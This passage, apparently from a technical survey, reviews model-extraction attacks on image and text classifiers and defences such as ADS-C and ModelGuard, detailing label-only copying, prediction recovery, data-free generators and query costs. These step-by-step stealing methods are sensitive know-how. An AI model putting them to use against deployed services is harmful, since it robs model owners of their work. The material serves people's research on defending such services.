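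The attacker must also decide to discard the scores. An attacker who unsuspectingly trains on distorted probabilities suffers the full damage. The stored answers already contain the labels, so the attacker can train one substitute on the probabilities and another on the labels without sending more queries. The better copy is the one that agrees more often with the victim's top class on some held-back answers. The same comparison would show that discarding the scores is a mistake when the victim is undefended. Some attackers try to repair distorted scores instead, an option that Tang and colleagues include in the *ModelGuard* benchmark.

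The last premise fails if anything else about the interface affects the attacker. An attacker who trains on labels but picks new queries by the victim's reported confidence still uses the scores, so a distortion will change which inputs enter the training set. The attacker can avoid this by picking queries by the substitute's confidence instead. Providers can also block accounts, limit the number of queries or respond slowly. At the half second per query that Khaled and colleagues measured for MAD, 50,000 queries sent one after another take about seven hours. This delay may hinder the attacker, but it does not make the labels any worse.

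### ADS-C, a defence that provably keeps the label

Ullah and Khojasteh's defence, ADS-C, adapts antidistillation sampling, a defence for language models, to classifiers. It allows a clean test because it keeps the top class on every query and they also trained a label-only attacker.

The defender first trains a small classifier, which Ullah and Khojasteh call the proxy student, as a stand-in for the attacker's substitute and keeps it secret. On held-out examples, the defender measures how far the proxy's probabilities are from the victim's and computes the gradient g of that disagreement with respect to the proxy's weights θ. Moving the weights along g makes the proxy a worse copy of the victim.

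Now suppose a training example teaches the proxy that input x belongs to class k. This moves the weights along the gradient of log pₖ(x; θ), where pₖ is the proxy's probability for class k. The harm done is, to a first approximation, the inner product of that gradient with g. The defender estimates it from two frozen copies of the proxy, one shifted by a small step ε along g and the other shifted against it:

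Δₖ = [ log pₖ(x; θ + εg) − log pₖ(x; θ − εg) ] / 2ε

A positive Δₖ means that a higher probability for class k would damage the student. The returned vector is

ỹ = softmax( log y + λΔ )

where λ sets the strength. Each query costs two extra forward passes through small networks.

Using the same λ for every input works badly because the victim's confidence varies widely between inputs. On CIFAR-100, the median gap between the top two logits was 5.5, but the gap was below 1 for 13.4% of inputs. A λ of 0.5 changed the victim's top class on 26.1% of inputs. It lowered the victim's accuracy by 12.2 points and the substitute's by only 5.9.

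ADS-C therefore gives each input its own limit. Let t be the top class. For every other class j, let gapⱼ = zₜ − zⱼ be the difference in the victim's logits, and let cⱼ = Δⱼ − Δₜ be the rate at which the perturbation closes that gap as λ grows. The strength for input x is

λ(x) = clip( min over j with cⱼ > 0 of (gapⱼ − m)/cⱼ , 0, λ )

The clip function sets negative values to 0 and values above the requested λ to λ. The small reserve m, 0.05 in the experiments, keeps the top class strictly ahead. If the distortion doesn't narrow the top class's lead over any other class, the input gets the full strength λ.

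Take the cat photograph again, with a requested λ of 1 and invented values for Δ.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.550 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Δ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gap to cat | – | 0.61 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| Largest safe strength | – | no limit | 1.65 | 0.59 |
| Returned at λ = 1 | 0.150 | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.745 |
| Returned at λ(x) = 0.59 | 0.387 | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.368 |

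At full strength the answer would change to truck. The limit stops the perturbation just short of that, with truck close behind cat.

The proof that the top class always survives is short. Softmax preserves differences between log-scores, so for every rival j

log ỹₜ − log ỹⱼ = gapⱼ − λ(x)cⱼ

If cⱼ is zero or negative, the right-hand side is at least gapⱼ. If cⱼ is positive and gapⱼ is at least m, the limit on λ(x) keeps the difference at m or more. If cⱼ is positive and gapⱼ is smaller than m, the formula sets λ(x) to zero and the difference stays at gapⱼ. The difference is positive in each case, provided the clean vector has a single top class. The proof does not depend on where x comes from, so the guarantee also covers out-of-distribution queries.

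### Testing the label-only attacker against ADS-C

Ullah and Khojasteh defended three image classifiers. The attacker had the victim's training images without their labels and sent each one once, a total of 50,000 queries for each CIFAR data set and 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attacker then trained a smaller network for 50 epochs. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs, with a requested λ of 3 where ADS-C was active.

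| | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, with or without ADS-C | 71.2% | 92.7% | 80.1% |
| Substitute, clean soft labels | 47.3% | 81.4% | 47.8% |
| Substitute, soft labels under ADS-C | 30.0% | 51.8% | 34.5% |
| Substitute, hard labels | 47.0% | 81.6% | not reported |

The hard-label row does not need separate figures for the defended and undefended victim, because Ullah and Khojasteh found that their top classes matched on all 50,000 queries for both CIFAR victims, at λ = 2 and λ = 3.

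An attacker who trained on the returned probabilities lost 17.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attacker would have switched to the labels and lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, which is well within the variation between runs.

Clean probabilities gave almost no advantage here because the victims were so confident. On CIFAR-10, the median total probability of the nine losing classes was less than one in a million, so a soft label was practically a hard label. When Ullah and Khojasteh softened the undefended CIFAR-100 victim's answers with a temperature of 4, the substitute's accuracy rose by 4.7 points. An attacker with precise clean probabilities can do this softening without the victim's help, so a fairer estimate of how much ADS-C lowers a capable attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about five points. On CIFAR-10, the same softening lowered the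 substitute's accuracy by a point, so there was still no advantage for ADS-C to remove.

The set-up also favoured the defence because the proxy always had the same architecture as the attacker's substitute, whereas a real defender would have to guess the substitute's architecture. Ullah and Khojasteh leave open whether an attacker could estimate the perturbation and subtract it. Repeating a query does not help with the estimate, since the same input always gets the same answer.

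### What the defence still achieves

Under ADS-C, training on the scores works less well than training on the labels that come with them, by 17.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who doesn't notice the distortion gets a bad copy, whose fidelity fell from 0.49 to 0.31 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.83 to 0.52 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who does notice can still use the labels, but loses any benefit the clean scores would have added. The guarantee that the top label is unchanged also helps this attacker, since anyone who knows about it knows that every label is genuine. Ullah and Khojasteh offer relaxed variants that give up part of the guarantee to remove this certainty.

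The provider could get the same protection against an adaptive attacker by returning only the label. Unlike label-only output, ADS-C also misleads careless attackers, but it does the same to honest customers who use the scores. On CIFAR-100, the perturbation gave the largest increase to a class at least five places below the top for 98% of inputs, so a customer who wants to know the likely alternatives may be badly misled. Ullah and Khojasteh reply that customers of a classifier read the label, but those customers would lose nothing if the provider withheld the scores.

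A provider can flatten the probabilities until they carry hardly any information and still report unchanged accuracy. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their accuracy comparison any result with an average L1 distortion above 1.0, which removed every Reverse Sigmoid entry.

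## Discarding the scores compared with restoring them

An attacker who keeps only the labels loses any advantage the clean probabilities would have given. An attacker using prediction recovery tries to regain that advantage by estimating the clean probabilities from the distorted ones and training the substitute on the estimates. If y is the clean vector and ỹ the returned one, the attacker wants a function r for which r(ỹ) is close to y. If recovery were perfect, the defence would have no effect.

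Recovering the scores requires more of the attacker, though, because most recovery methods have to simulate the defence. An attacker can read off the top class without knowing what the defender did to the rest of the vector. A bad estimate of the scores can also be worse training data than the label alone.

### Averaging several answers

Random noise is the easiest distortion to remove. If the defender adds fresh zero-mean noise to every answer, the attacker can send the same picture M times and average the answers, which divides the noise variance by M. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the M answers has a smaller worst-case squared error for *Caliber*'s Gaussian noise on the logits. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore takes 100 queries per picture, or five million for a set of 50,000 pictures.

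A defender can block this by deriving the noise seed from the input, so that a repeated query gets the same answer. The attacker then has to send near-duplicates, which leave the clean prediction almost unchanged but draw different noise. Wang and colleagues stress that their proof covers only the recovery of a single input's logits. A substitute model trained on many different pictures also averages out noise across them, and the paper leaves open how many queries full extraction requires.

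In the smoothing attack, the attacker queries the victim with near-duplicates of each picture and uses the average answer as the label of the original. The version that Tang and colleagues tested for *ModelGuard* uses three randomly cropped and flipped copies. This can help even when the victim returns only labels. If the victim labels two copies of a cat photograph "cat" and one "dog", the average is two thirds cat and one third dog, which is a rough soft label made from hard ones.

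Smoothing takes three times as many queries, and altered pictures can also get worse answers. Against an undefended bird classifier, it lowered the substitute's accuracy from 71.3% to 66.1%. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on another defence, reports a drop from 87.4% to 65.4% against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Training a network to undo the distortion

Most of the perturbation defences described so far are fixed functions of the prediction or the input, so there is no noise to average away. D-DAE, an attack from 2023, learns the inverse instead:

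1. The attacker trains several small classifiers, called shadow models, on public images.
2. They run their query pictures through the shadow models and collect the clean probability vectors.
3. They apply the defence to each of these vectors, which gives pairs of distorted and clean predictions.
4. They train a "restorer" network to predict the clean vector of each pair from the distorted one.
5. They pass the victim's answers through the restorer and train the substitute on the result.

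Tang and colleagues used 20 shadow models and a three-layer restorer, with a million training pairs, and assumed the attacker knew the defence. The full attack does not need that knowledge, because it starts with a detector that guesses the defence from the pattern of the answers. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes the same two stages and reports gains in substitute accuracy of up to 82.42% against four defences. It also reports promising results on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++, where the attacker did not know which defence, if any, was in use.

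The restorer learns from the shadow models' predictions, so it can fail when the victim's predictions look different or when the defence is hard to imitate. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a system that changes scores, and sometimes labels, to plant a watermark by which the owner can later recognise a copy. On CIFAR-10, a substitute trained directly on the watermarked answers reached 83.2% accuracy, and one trained on the labels alone reached 81.6%. When D-DAE was used to restore the answers first, accuracy was 61.1% and the watermark was stronger than before.

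Recovery matters more when the model does not output a label. An encoder returns a long vector of features instead of class probabilities, so an attacker cannot take the top class. *BESA* (2025) extends detection and recovery to encoders. It replaces the earlier kind of restorer, designed for short vectors of class scores, with a generative model suited to larger and more complex outputs.

### The Bayes attack

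Tang and colleagues asked what the best possible recovery would be. Suppose the attacker knows the defence and wants the smallest expected squared error. Several clean vectors may lead to the same returned vector, and the best estimate is their mean, weighted by how likely each one is:

r*(ỹ) = E[ y | ỹ ]

The Bayes attack computes this by brute force. The attacker lists possible clean vectors, applies the defence to each, and stores both versions in a lookup table. For each answer from the victim, they find the entries whose distorted version matches it and average the clean versions.

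Suppose a defence rounds scores to one decimal place and returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the table has three matches: (0.62, 0.27, 0.11), (0.58, 0.33, 0.09) and (0.57, 0.30, 0.13). The attacker's estimate is their average, (0.59, 0.30, 0.11). If only one clean vector could have produced the returned vector, the attacker would recover it exactly, however large the distortion.

A complete table is impossible with hundreds of classes, so the experiments used a "partial" Bayes attack. It treats each answer separately and samples only 20 candidates around each of the 50,000 clean predictions, a million entries in all. This helps the attacker considerably, because a real attacker does not have the clean predictions. Tang and colleagues reply that the attacker isn't told which prediction belongs to which picture, and that they spread the candidates out to imitate ignorance. Even so, the results are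 better read as a stress test of the defences than as a forecast of what a real attacker would achieve.

### The ModelGuard benchmark

The benchmark's four victims are classifiers trained on Caltech-256 (256 object classes), CUB-200 (200 bird classes) and the two CIFAR data sets. The main attacker sent each victim 50,000 pictures from a general collection and trained a substitute with the same architecture, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The Reverse Sigmoid and MAD defences kept the top class and held the L1 distortion to about 1.0.

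Tang and colleagues also tested two defences of their own. ModelGuard-W is designed for an attacker who uses the scores largely unchanged. It moves probability towards the classes with the lowest original scores, as far as the distortion budget and the top-class constraint allow. With a budget of 0.80, the cat photograph's four-class vector changes from (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05) to (0.45, 0, 0.10, 0.45), with cat still very slightly ahead of truck.

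The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent, first for Caltech-256 and then for the birds.

| Attacker's method | No defence | Reverse Sigmoid | MAD | ModelGuard-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as returned | 83.0 / 71.3 | 76.9 / 57.7 | 66.2 / 49.9 | 56.0 / 32.1 |
| Labels only | 72.5 / 49.1 | 72.5 / 49.1 | 72.5 / 49.1 | 72.5 / 49.1 |
| Smoothing | 81.3 / 66.1 | 76.0 / 53.2 | 68.4 / 48.8 | 53.5 / 29.8 |
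| D-DAE | 83.0 / 71.3 | 80.8 / 61.4 | 80.2 / 60.9 | 51.0 / 23.1 |
| Partial Bayes | 83.0 / 71.3 | 82.8 / 71.4 | 82.8 / 71.2 | 80.8 / 67.7 |

The label-only row is constant because all three defences leave the labels unchanged. But ignoring the scores is not always the better choice. Reverse Sigmoid distorted them so little that a substitute trained on the distorted scores still beat one trained on labels.

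Partial Bayes recovery almost completely undid Reverse Sigmoid and MAD. Many clean vectors can produce the same Reverse Sigmoid output, but this ambiguity gave almost no protection here. D-DAE better represents a realistic attacker because it does not use the victim's clean predictions. Against these two defences, it still beat label-only training by about 8 points on Caltech-256 and 12 on the bird dataset. Against ModelGuard-W, D-DAE did worse than training on the distorted scores unchanged, and label-only training was a much safer choice.

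Labels could also work better when the attacker had few natural pictures. A second attacker started with 1,000 pictures and altered them to generate the rest of its queries. On the bird classifier protected by MAD, this attacker reached 11.5% with labels and 5.9% with partial Bayes recovery, compared with 28.5% with clean scores.

The order reverses when the defence falsifies labels, and restoring the scores works better than discarding them. Against Adaptive Misinformation, the main attacker's substitute bird classifier reached 27.3% with labels alone and 71.6% with partial Bayes recovery. However, the benchmark let the attacker reproduce every defence exactly, which in this case would require the private network that the defender uses to generate wrong answers.

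### Merging predictions so that nobody can separate them

ModelGuard-S is designed to withstand the best possible recovery. It uses quantisation, which replaces many different clean vectors with one shared vector. An attacker who sees the shared vector can't tell which clean vector it replaced, even with full knowledge of the method.

The defender keeps an ordered list of reference vectors for each top class. For each query, the defender computes the clean vector and searches the list belonging to that vector's top class for a reference within the distortion budget ε of it. If there is none, the defender adds the clean vector to the end of the list. The defender then returns the first reference on the list within ε of the clean vector. The label never changes because every reference on the list has the same top class.

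With ε = 0.5, four photographs of cats might go as follows.

| Clean vector (cat, dog, fox, truck) | Returned vector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05) | unchanged | The list is empty, so this becomes reference A |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04) | A | Distance to A is 0.30 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | unchanged | Distance to A is 0.84, so this becomes reference B |
| (0.79, 0.11, 0.05, 0.05) | A | B is closer, but A is within 0.5 and comes first |

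The counterintuitive choice in the last row keeps the answers consistent. If the defender always chose the nearest reference, a picture queried before B existed could get a different answer afterwards, and the change would reveal that its clean vector lay closer to B than to A. Tang and colleagues tested this version by sending 50,000 queries twice, and between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the victim. For the Caltech-256 answers that changed, averaging the two replies cut the mean recovery error from 0.300 to 0.193. Too few answers changed to affect the substitute's accuracy much, but the ordered list prevents this leak completely.

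The theory behind ModelGuard-S is a lower bound on the error of any recovery method. Let Y be the clean vectors for N queries over C classes, and Ỹ the returned ones. The conditional entropy h(Y | Ỹ) measures how uncertain the clean vectors remain after the attacker has seen the answers. Then for every r

E‖r(Ỹ) − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp( 2h(Y | Ỹ) / NC )

so more remaining uncertainty means a larger unavoidable error. The proof starts from the fact that the best estimate is the mean of the candidates. Its expected squared error is their total variance, and a given entropy requires at least a certain amount of variance. (Strictly, C should be one less than the number of classes, because the last probability follows from the others and the entropy is finite only without it.)

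If a single probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval 0.4 wide, the bound gives a mean squared error of at least 0.0094. The best estimate, the middle of the interval, has a mean squared error of 0.0133. If the attacker can narrow the interval to a point, the bound falls to zero.

The bound concerns the recovered probabilities, but a substitute model can perform well without them. A label-only attacker knows very little about the losing classes and still gets 72.5% on Caltech-256, with or without ModelGuard-S.

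### Returning only the label

Label-only output is an extreme form of quantisation, in which all inputs assigned to the same class share one output vector. The table compares it with ModelGuard-S at a distortion budget of 1.0. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and "best attack" means the most successful attack Tang and colleagues tried.

| | Caltech-256 | Birds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
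| Victim | 85.7 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 93.7 |
| Substitute, clean scores | 83.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 87.3 |
| Substitute, labels only | 72.5 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 83.5 |
| Best attack on label-only output | 75.8 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 86.2 |
| Best attack on ModelGuard-S | 75.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 85.4 |

Smoothing was the best attack on label-only output in all four cases, so the accuracy of ordinary training on labels understates what an attacker can achieve. Returning the label alone protects at least as well as ModelGuard-S, as was also true of ADS-C. ModelGuard-S appears slightly stronger on three of the victims, but an attacker can discard its scores and run the same smoothing attack on the labels, which would raise accuracy on Caltech-256 from 75.2% to 75.8%.

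ModelGuard-S gives roughly the same protection as label-only output while keeping the scores more useful. Its largest L1 distortion was 1.00, against up to 1.99 for label-only output. Tang and colleagues also tested whether the victim's low confidence could still be used to flag out-of-distribution pictures. They measured the chance that a familiar picture gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. With bare labels this is 50%, because every answer looks equally certain. Under ModelGuard-S it stayed at 80% or more for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases above 70% until the budget reached 1.5. The victims had extra training to be unsure about unrelated images, so an ordinary classifier might do worse on this test.

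Neither option prevents functional copying. With smoothing, the label-only attacker reached 92% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 88% on Caltech-256, but only 65% on the bird dataset. Sanyal and colleagues, who copied models through label-only interfaces, argue that any reasonably accurate model leaks information that could be used to extract it.

### How much the scores are worth

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, using clean scores instead of labels gained attackers 22 points on the bird dataset, about 10 on Caltech-256 and CIFAR-100, and 4 on CIFAR-10. In Ullah and Khojasteh's tests of ADS-C, the gain was almost zero. This difference matters to a provider deciding whether to withhold scores.

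The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 appears in both studies with a gap of 10.4 points in one and 0.3 in the other. The studies differ more in their query pictures. The ADS-C attacker sent the victim's own training images, for which classifiers tend to assign one class a very high probability. The *ModelGuard* attacker sent pictures from general collections, many of which belonged to none of the victim's classes. Keeping only the label discards more information for such pictures, as with the general photograph that a bird classifier labelled a hummingbird. The victims' extra training on unrelated images probably added to this. The substitutes also differed in architecture and pretraining. Neither study varies these factors one at a time.

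The softening test by Ullah and Khojasteh varied how much the scores reveal while keeping the pictures and classes fixed. Besides the gain on CIFAR-100 already described, a temperature of 4 added 1.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 10 lowered the median confidence to 0.42, the same as for the softened CIFAR-100 victim, but the substitute did 5.2 points worse. Spreading out the probability helps an attacker only if the scores for the losing classes contain useful information, and with ten very different classes they may contain little.

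## How attackers train a good copy from labels alone

An attacker who trains on labels can't see which other classes had high scores, and the copy may overfit. A hard label assigns complete certainty to one class, even for a picture that belongs to none of the victim's classes, and a large network can memorise a few thousand such labels without learning much that helps on new pictures. *Black-Box Dissector* reports that earlier attacks lost up to 30.5% in accuracy when they had to use labels instead of probabilities.

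Most attackers want only a substitute that behaves like the victim model. However, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered the weights of small networks from labels.

### Choosing which pictures to label

*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents an active-learning attack on large classifiers. The attacker starts with a random batch of pictures. Before each later round, they run the remaining pictures through the current substitute, which requires no queries, and use its probability vectors to choose the next batch.

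Pal and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which pictures to send for labelling. The uncertainty rule selects the pictures with the highest entropy, −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, where q is the substitute's probability vector. A picture with the vector (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17 and one with (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10) has 1.25, so the attacker sends the second. The k-center rule selects the picture whose vector is furthest from those of the pictures already labelled, which keeps the batch varied. A third rule, DFAL, selects pictures that need only a tiny alteration to change the substitute's answer. They also combined DFAL with k-center.

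The victim models were small image classifiers, and the attacker drew on 120,000 downsized ImageNet photographs. The table gives fidelity in per cent. Every column except the first uses the best selection rule.

| Victim | 30,000 labels, random choice | 30,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 10,000 probability vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.8 | 78.4 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
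| Traffic signs | 83.8 | 86.7 | 72.7 | 86.9 |

Careful selection added three points at most. The number of labels mattered far more. 30,000 labels gave about the same fidelity as 10,000 probability vectors. At one to two dollars per thousand queries, the 20,000 extra queries would cost $20 to $40.

The attacker does need real pictures. When Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 images of random noise to the CIFAR-10 victim, fidelity was 10.6%, about the same as guessing. Many of the victims' classes rarely came up as labels for noise, so the substitute could not learn them.

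The same method worked on text. Pal and colleagues used Wikipedia passages as queries to copy two film-review classifiers and one news-topic classifier. With 30,000 labels, fidelity was between 83% and 87%, two to four points higher than with random passages.

### Covering part of the picture

In *Black-Box Dissector*, the attacker tries to learn a second class from a picture they have already used. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with a dog behind it, and the victim returns "cat". If the attacker covers the cat and sends the picture again, the victim may return "dog".

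To find the region to cover, the attacker uses Grad-CAM, a method for mapping which parts of a picture raise the score of a class. An image network computes many internal feature maps, Aᵏ, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each position. Grad-CAM measures how strongly each map affects the score F for class c and adds the maps up with those weights:

αₖ = average over positions of ∂Fᶜ/∂Aᵏ

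S = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

This calculation needs access to the network's internals, so the attacker applies it to the substitute. They fill a rectangle with random pixel values, choosing its centre at random but favouring positions where S is high. They make several versions of each picture and keep the one for which the substitute gives the original label the lowest probability. From these, they send the victim the pictures that the substitute now classifies most confidently, since their labels are the most likely to have changed. The covered pictures count towards the query budget.

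If the victim's label changes, the attacker has found a second class in the picture. If it stays the same, *Black-Box Dissector* infers that the substitute relied on the wrong region. Training the substitute on both versions of the picture with the same label then makes it rely less on that region. An unchanged label could also mean that the rectangle left enough of the cat visible.

The second part of the method addresses overfitting. The attacker takes pictures that they have not sent to the victim, covers random rectangles in N copies of each, and averages the substitute's outputs:

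ŷ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th covered copy of picture x. The average serves as a soft label when they train the next substitute. This resembles the smoothing attack in the *ModelGuard* benchmark, but it averages the substitute's answers, not the victim's, and so costs no queries.

*Black-Box Dissector* compares its method with earlier attacks on the same victim models. Every attack used the same pool of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and 30,000 label-only queries, and each substitute had the same architecture as its victim. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

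| | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Caltech-256 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 91.6 | 96.5 | 78.4 | 77.1 |
| Knockoff Nets | 74.4 | 84.5 | 55.3 | 28.0 |
| ActiveThief, best rule | 75.6 | 89.9 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| *Black-Box Dissector*, random pictures | 80.5 | 91.6 | 61.4 | 36.3 |
| *Black-Box Dissector*, k-center pictures | 79.3 | 90.7 | 63.8 | 44.4 |

The largest gain over earlier attacks was 9.8 points, on the bird classifier (the paper's abstract gives 8.27). Most of that gain came from combining the method with k-center selection, which helped on the two victims with hundreds of classes and slightly hurt on the two with ten classes. Even so, the bird substitute reached only 58% of its victim's accuracy, compared with 88% on CIFAR-10.

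On CIFAR-10, removing the targeted covering lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 76.1%, close to that of the best earlier attack. Covering random regions instead gave 77.1%, so most of the gain came from the map of important regions.

The averaged soft labels contributed less. Without them, accuracy was 79.0%. Doubling the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, brought that back to 80.1% and raised the full method's accuracy to 81.7%. The original settings therefore did too little to prevent overfitting, and a stronger penalty might also have improved the earlier attacks.

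The better copies were also more useful for further attacks. Adversarial examples made on the *Black-Box Dissector* copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier fooled the victim 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the best earlier copy. In a test on a commercial waste-sorting classifier from Amazon's marketplace, the method's copy was 12.6 and 7.3 points more accurate than the copies from two earlier attacks.

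### Why estimating gradients requires scores

Some attackers have no suitable pictures, so they train a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into images. Many papers call such attacks "data-free", but *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found that the term has two meanings. Strictly, it means that the attacker uses no real data at any stage, but some papers also use it when the attacker trains the substitute only on generated images and may train the generator on real ones. An attacker who does so needs a collection of pictures, as a Knockoff Nets attacker does.

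Two well-known attacks of 2021, MAZE and DFME, train the generator to find images on which victim and substitute disagree. To improve an image, the attacker has to know how the victim's output would change if the pixels changed. They cannot compute this gradient without the victim's weights, so they estimate it from queries. They move the image x a small distance ε in a direction u and calculate

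[ f(x + εu) − f(x) ] / ε

where f is the victim's output. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.300 to 0.302. The estimated slope is 0.2, so moving further in this direction should make the image look more like a dog to the victim.

With hard labels, the victim usually returns the same label, such as "cat", before and after a small change to an image x, so the estimated slope is zero. The label changes only if x lies right beside the border between two classes, so nearly every query doesn't indicate how to adjust the generator. A larger change would cross a border more often but would no longer measure the slope at x. Even when the victim returns probabilities, DFME and MAZE need about 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model.

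### Using the substitute's gradients instead

Sanyal and colleagues avoid the problem by training the generator with gradients from the substitute instead of the victim. The attacker owns the substitute, so its gradients can be computed exactly and without queries. As the substitute's labels come to match the victim's, its gradients become more useful for training the generator.

Two losses train the generator. For the first, a third network learns to distinguish generated images from a stock of reference pictures, and the generator learns to fool it. The generated images therefore come to resemble the reference pictures. The second loss spreads the images across the victim's classes:

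L = Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

Here αⱼ is the substitute's average probability for class j over a batch of images. If the substitute is certain that every image shows a cat, L is 0. If the batch covers ten classes equally, L reaches its lowest possible value, −log 10 (about −2.30). Class diversity matters particularly with hard labels, because a substitute learns almost nothing about a class that the victim never returns. The class-diversity loss improved accuracy by about six points.

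The attacker alternates between one training step for the generator and one for the substitute. Sanyal and colleagues used 8 million queries against a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.6% accuracy. They tried real reference pictures from CIFAR-100 classes that are not in CIFAR-10, and 50,000 computer-drawn images of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. They then repeated the attack with full probabilities and 20 million queries.

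| Reference pictures | Substitute, labels only | Substitute, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 92.1% | 94.0% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Drawn shapes | 84.5% | 91.2% |

The difference between the columns overstates the value of probabilities, because the attacker who received them also had two and a half times as many queries. DFME, which uses probabilities and 20 million queries, reached 88.1% against a victim of nearly the same accuracy.

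Real reference pictures helped only if they were varied enough or similar enough to the victim's data. With house numbers or celebrity faces as references, the copy's accuracy was 84.8% and 85.8% respectively, hardly better than with drawn shapes. The difference was much larger on CIFAR-100, where 10 million queries against a victim with 78.5% accuracy gave a copy with 72.8% accuracy using CIFAR-10 pictures and 43.6% using shapes.

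An earlier label-only attack, ZSDB3KD, needed 4 billion queries and reached 50.2% on CIFAR-10. Sanyal and colleagues' attack with drawn shapes used 8 million queries and reached 85.9% against a similar victim. Those queries would still cost $8,000 to $16,000.

### Copying robustness as well as accuracy

Some developers make a classifier harder to fool through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, so the robustness is valuable in itself. A substitute can match the victim on ordinary pictures without inheriting that robustness.

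Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, set out to copy both. Whether a small alteration changes a prediction depends on how close the picture lies to a border between classes, so they concentrate their queries near those borders. They start from a generated image and change it in ten steps, each of which increases the entropy H of the substitute's prediction q:

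x ← x + 0.03 · sign(∇ₓ H(q(x)))

The attacker alters an image that the substitute confidently classifies as a cat, moving it towards a region where the substitute rates cat and dog about equally likely. The victim's label then shows which side of the victim's own border the new image is on. Binary search for a hidden threshold works the same way, by querying where the answer is most uncertain.

An older method also looks for uncertain images, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between the substitute's prediction and equal probabilities for all K classes. Yuan and colleagues argue that this crowds the queries into the spot where all the classes meet, while their high-entropy images spread along the borders. The two objectives as written in the paper are equivalent, however, since

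KL(q ‖ uniform) = log K − H(q)

The older method also limits how far each pixel may move, which is a more important difference. In a test with real pictures, restoring this limit lowered the substitute's accuracy on adversarial examples from 19.0% to 15.9%, while restoring only the older objective lowered it to 18.3%.

In the full attack, the generator again learns from the substitute's gradients. The attacker stores every generated batch and trains the substitute on samples from the whole store, because a substitute trained only on the newest images forgets what it learned from earlier ones. Each training step sends a batch of 256 altered images to the victim, so 300 rounds of 500 steps require 38.4 million queries.

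The main CIFAR-10 victim had 82.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 47.9% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8 out of 255. The substitute reached 77.9% and 39.5%. Halving the budget lowered ordinary accuracy by two to four points and robust accuracy by three to five, depending on which part of the training the researchers shortened. On CIFAR-100, the victim had 56.8% and 26.8%, and the substitute reached 51.9% and 19.3%. The CIFAR-100 batches were twice as large, which implies 76.8 million queries.

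Simply applying adversarial training to the substitute worked badly. With generated images on CIFAR-10, it gave 36.2% ordinary and 11.4% robust accuracy.

Adversarial examples made on the robust copy also fooled the CIFAR-10 victim more often, 24.6% of the time compared with 14.5% for a copy made with Sanyal and colleagues' method. An attacker with full access to the victim's weights succeeded 31.3% of the time. The experiment shows that labels reveal robustness, but 38.4 million queries would cost $38,000 to $77,000 at the usual prices, far more than training a CIFAR-10 classifier.

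### Reducing the number of queries

In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tried to make generated images useful with far fewer queries. They point out that many generators learn to produce images that the substitute classifies confidently. The victim usually gives such an image the same label, so the substitute learns little from the query. Images on which the two models disagree are more useful.

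The attacker cannot know in advance where the substitute and the target model disagree, but they are most likely to disagree near the substitute's class borders. Pei and colleagues therefore add a loss equal to the variance of the substitute's class probabilities. In a four-class problem, a confident prediction of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has a variance of 0.173, a two-way tie has 0.0625, and a four-way tie has 0. Minimising the variance alone favours the few places where all four classes meet over the much longer borders between pairs of classes. Another loss corrects for this by pushing images with the same intended class apart.

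The method also creates extra training examples without extra queries. If the victim and the substitute give an image the same label, the attacker flips or rotates the image and reuses that label. The label usually still applies, because such images tend to lie far from a decision boundary. Images on which the models disagree stay unaltered and count five times as much in training.

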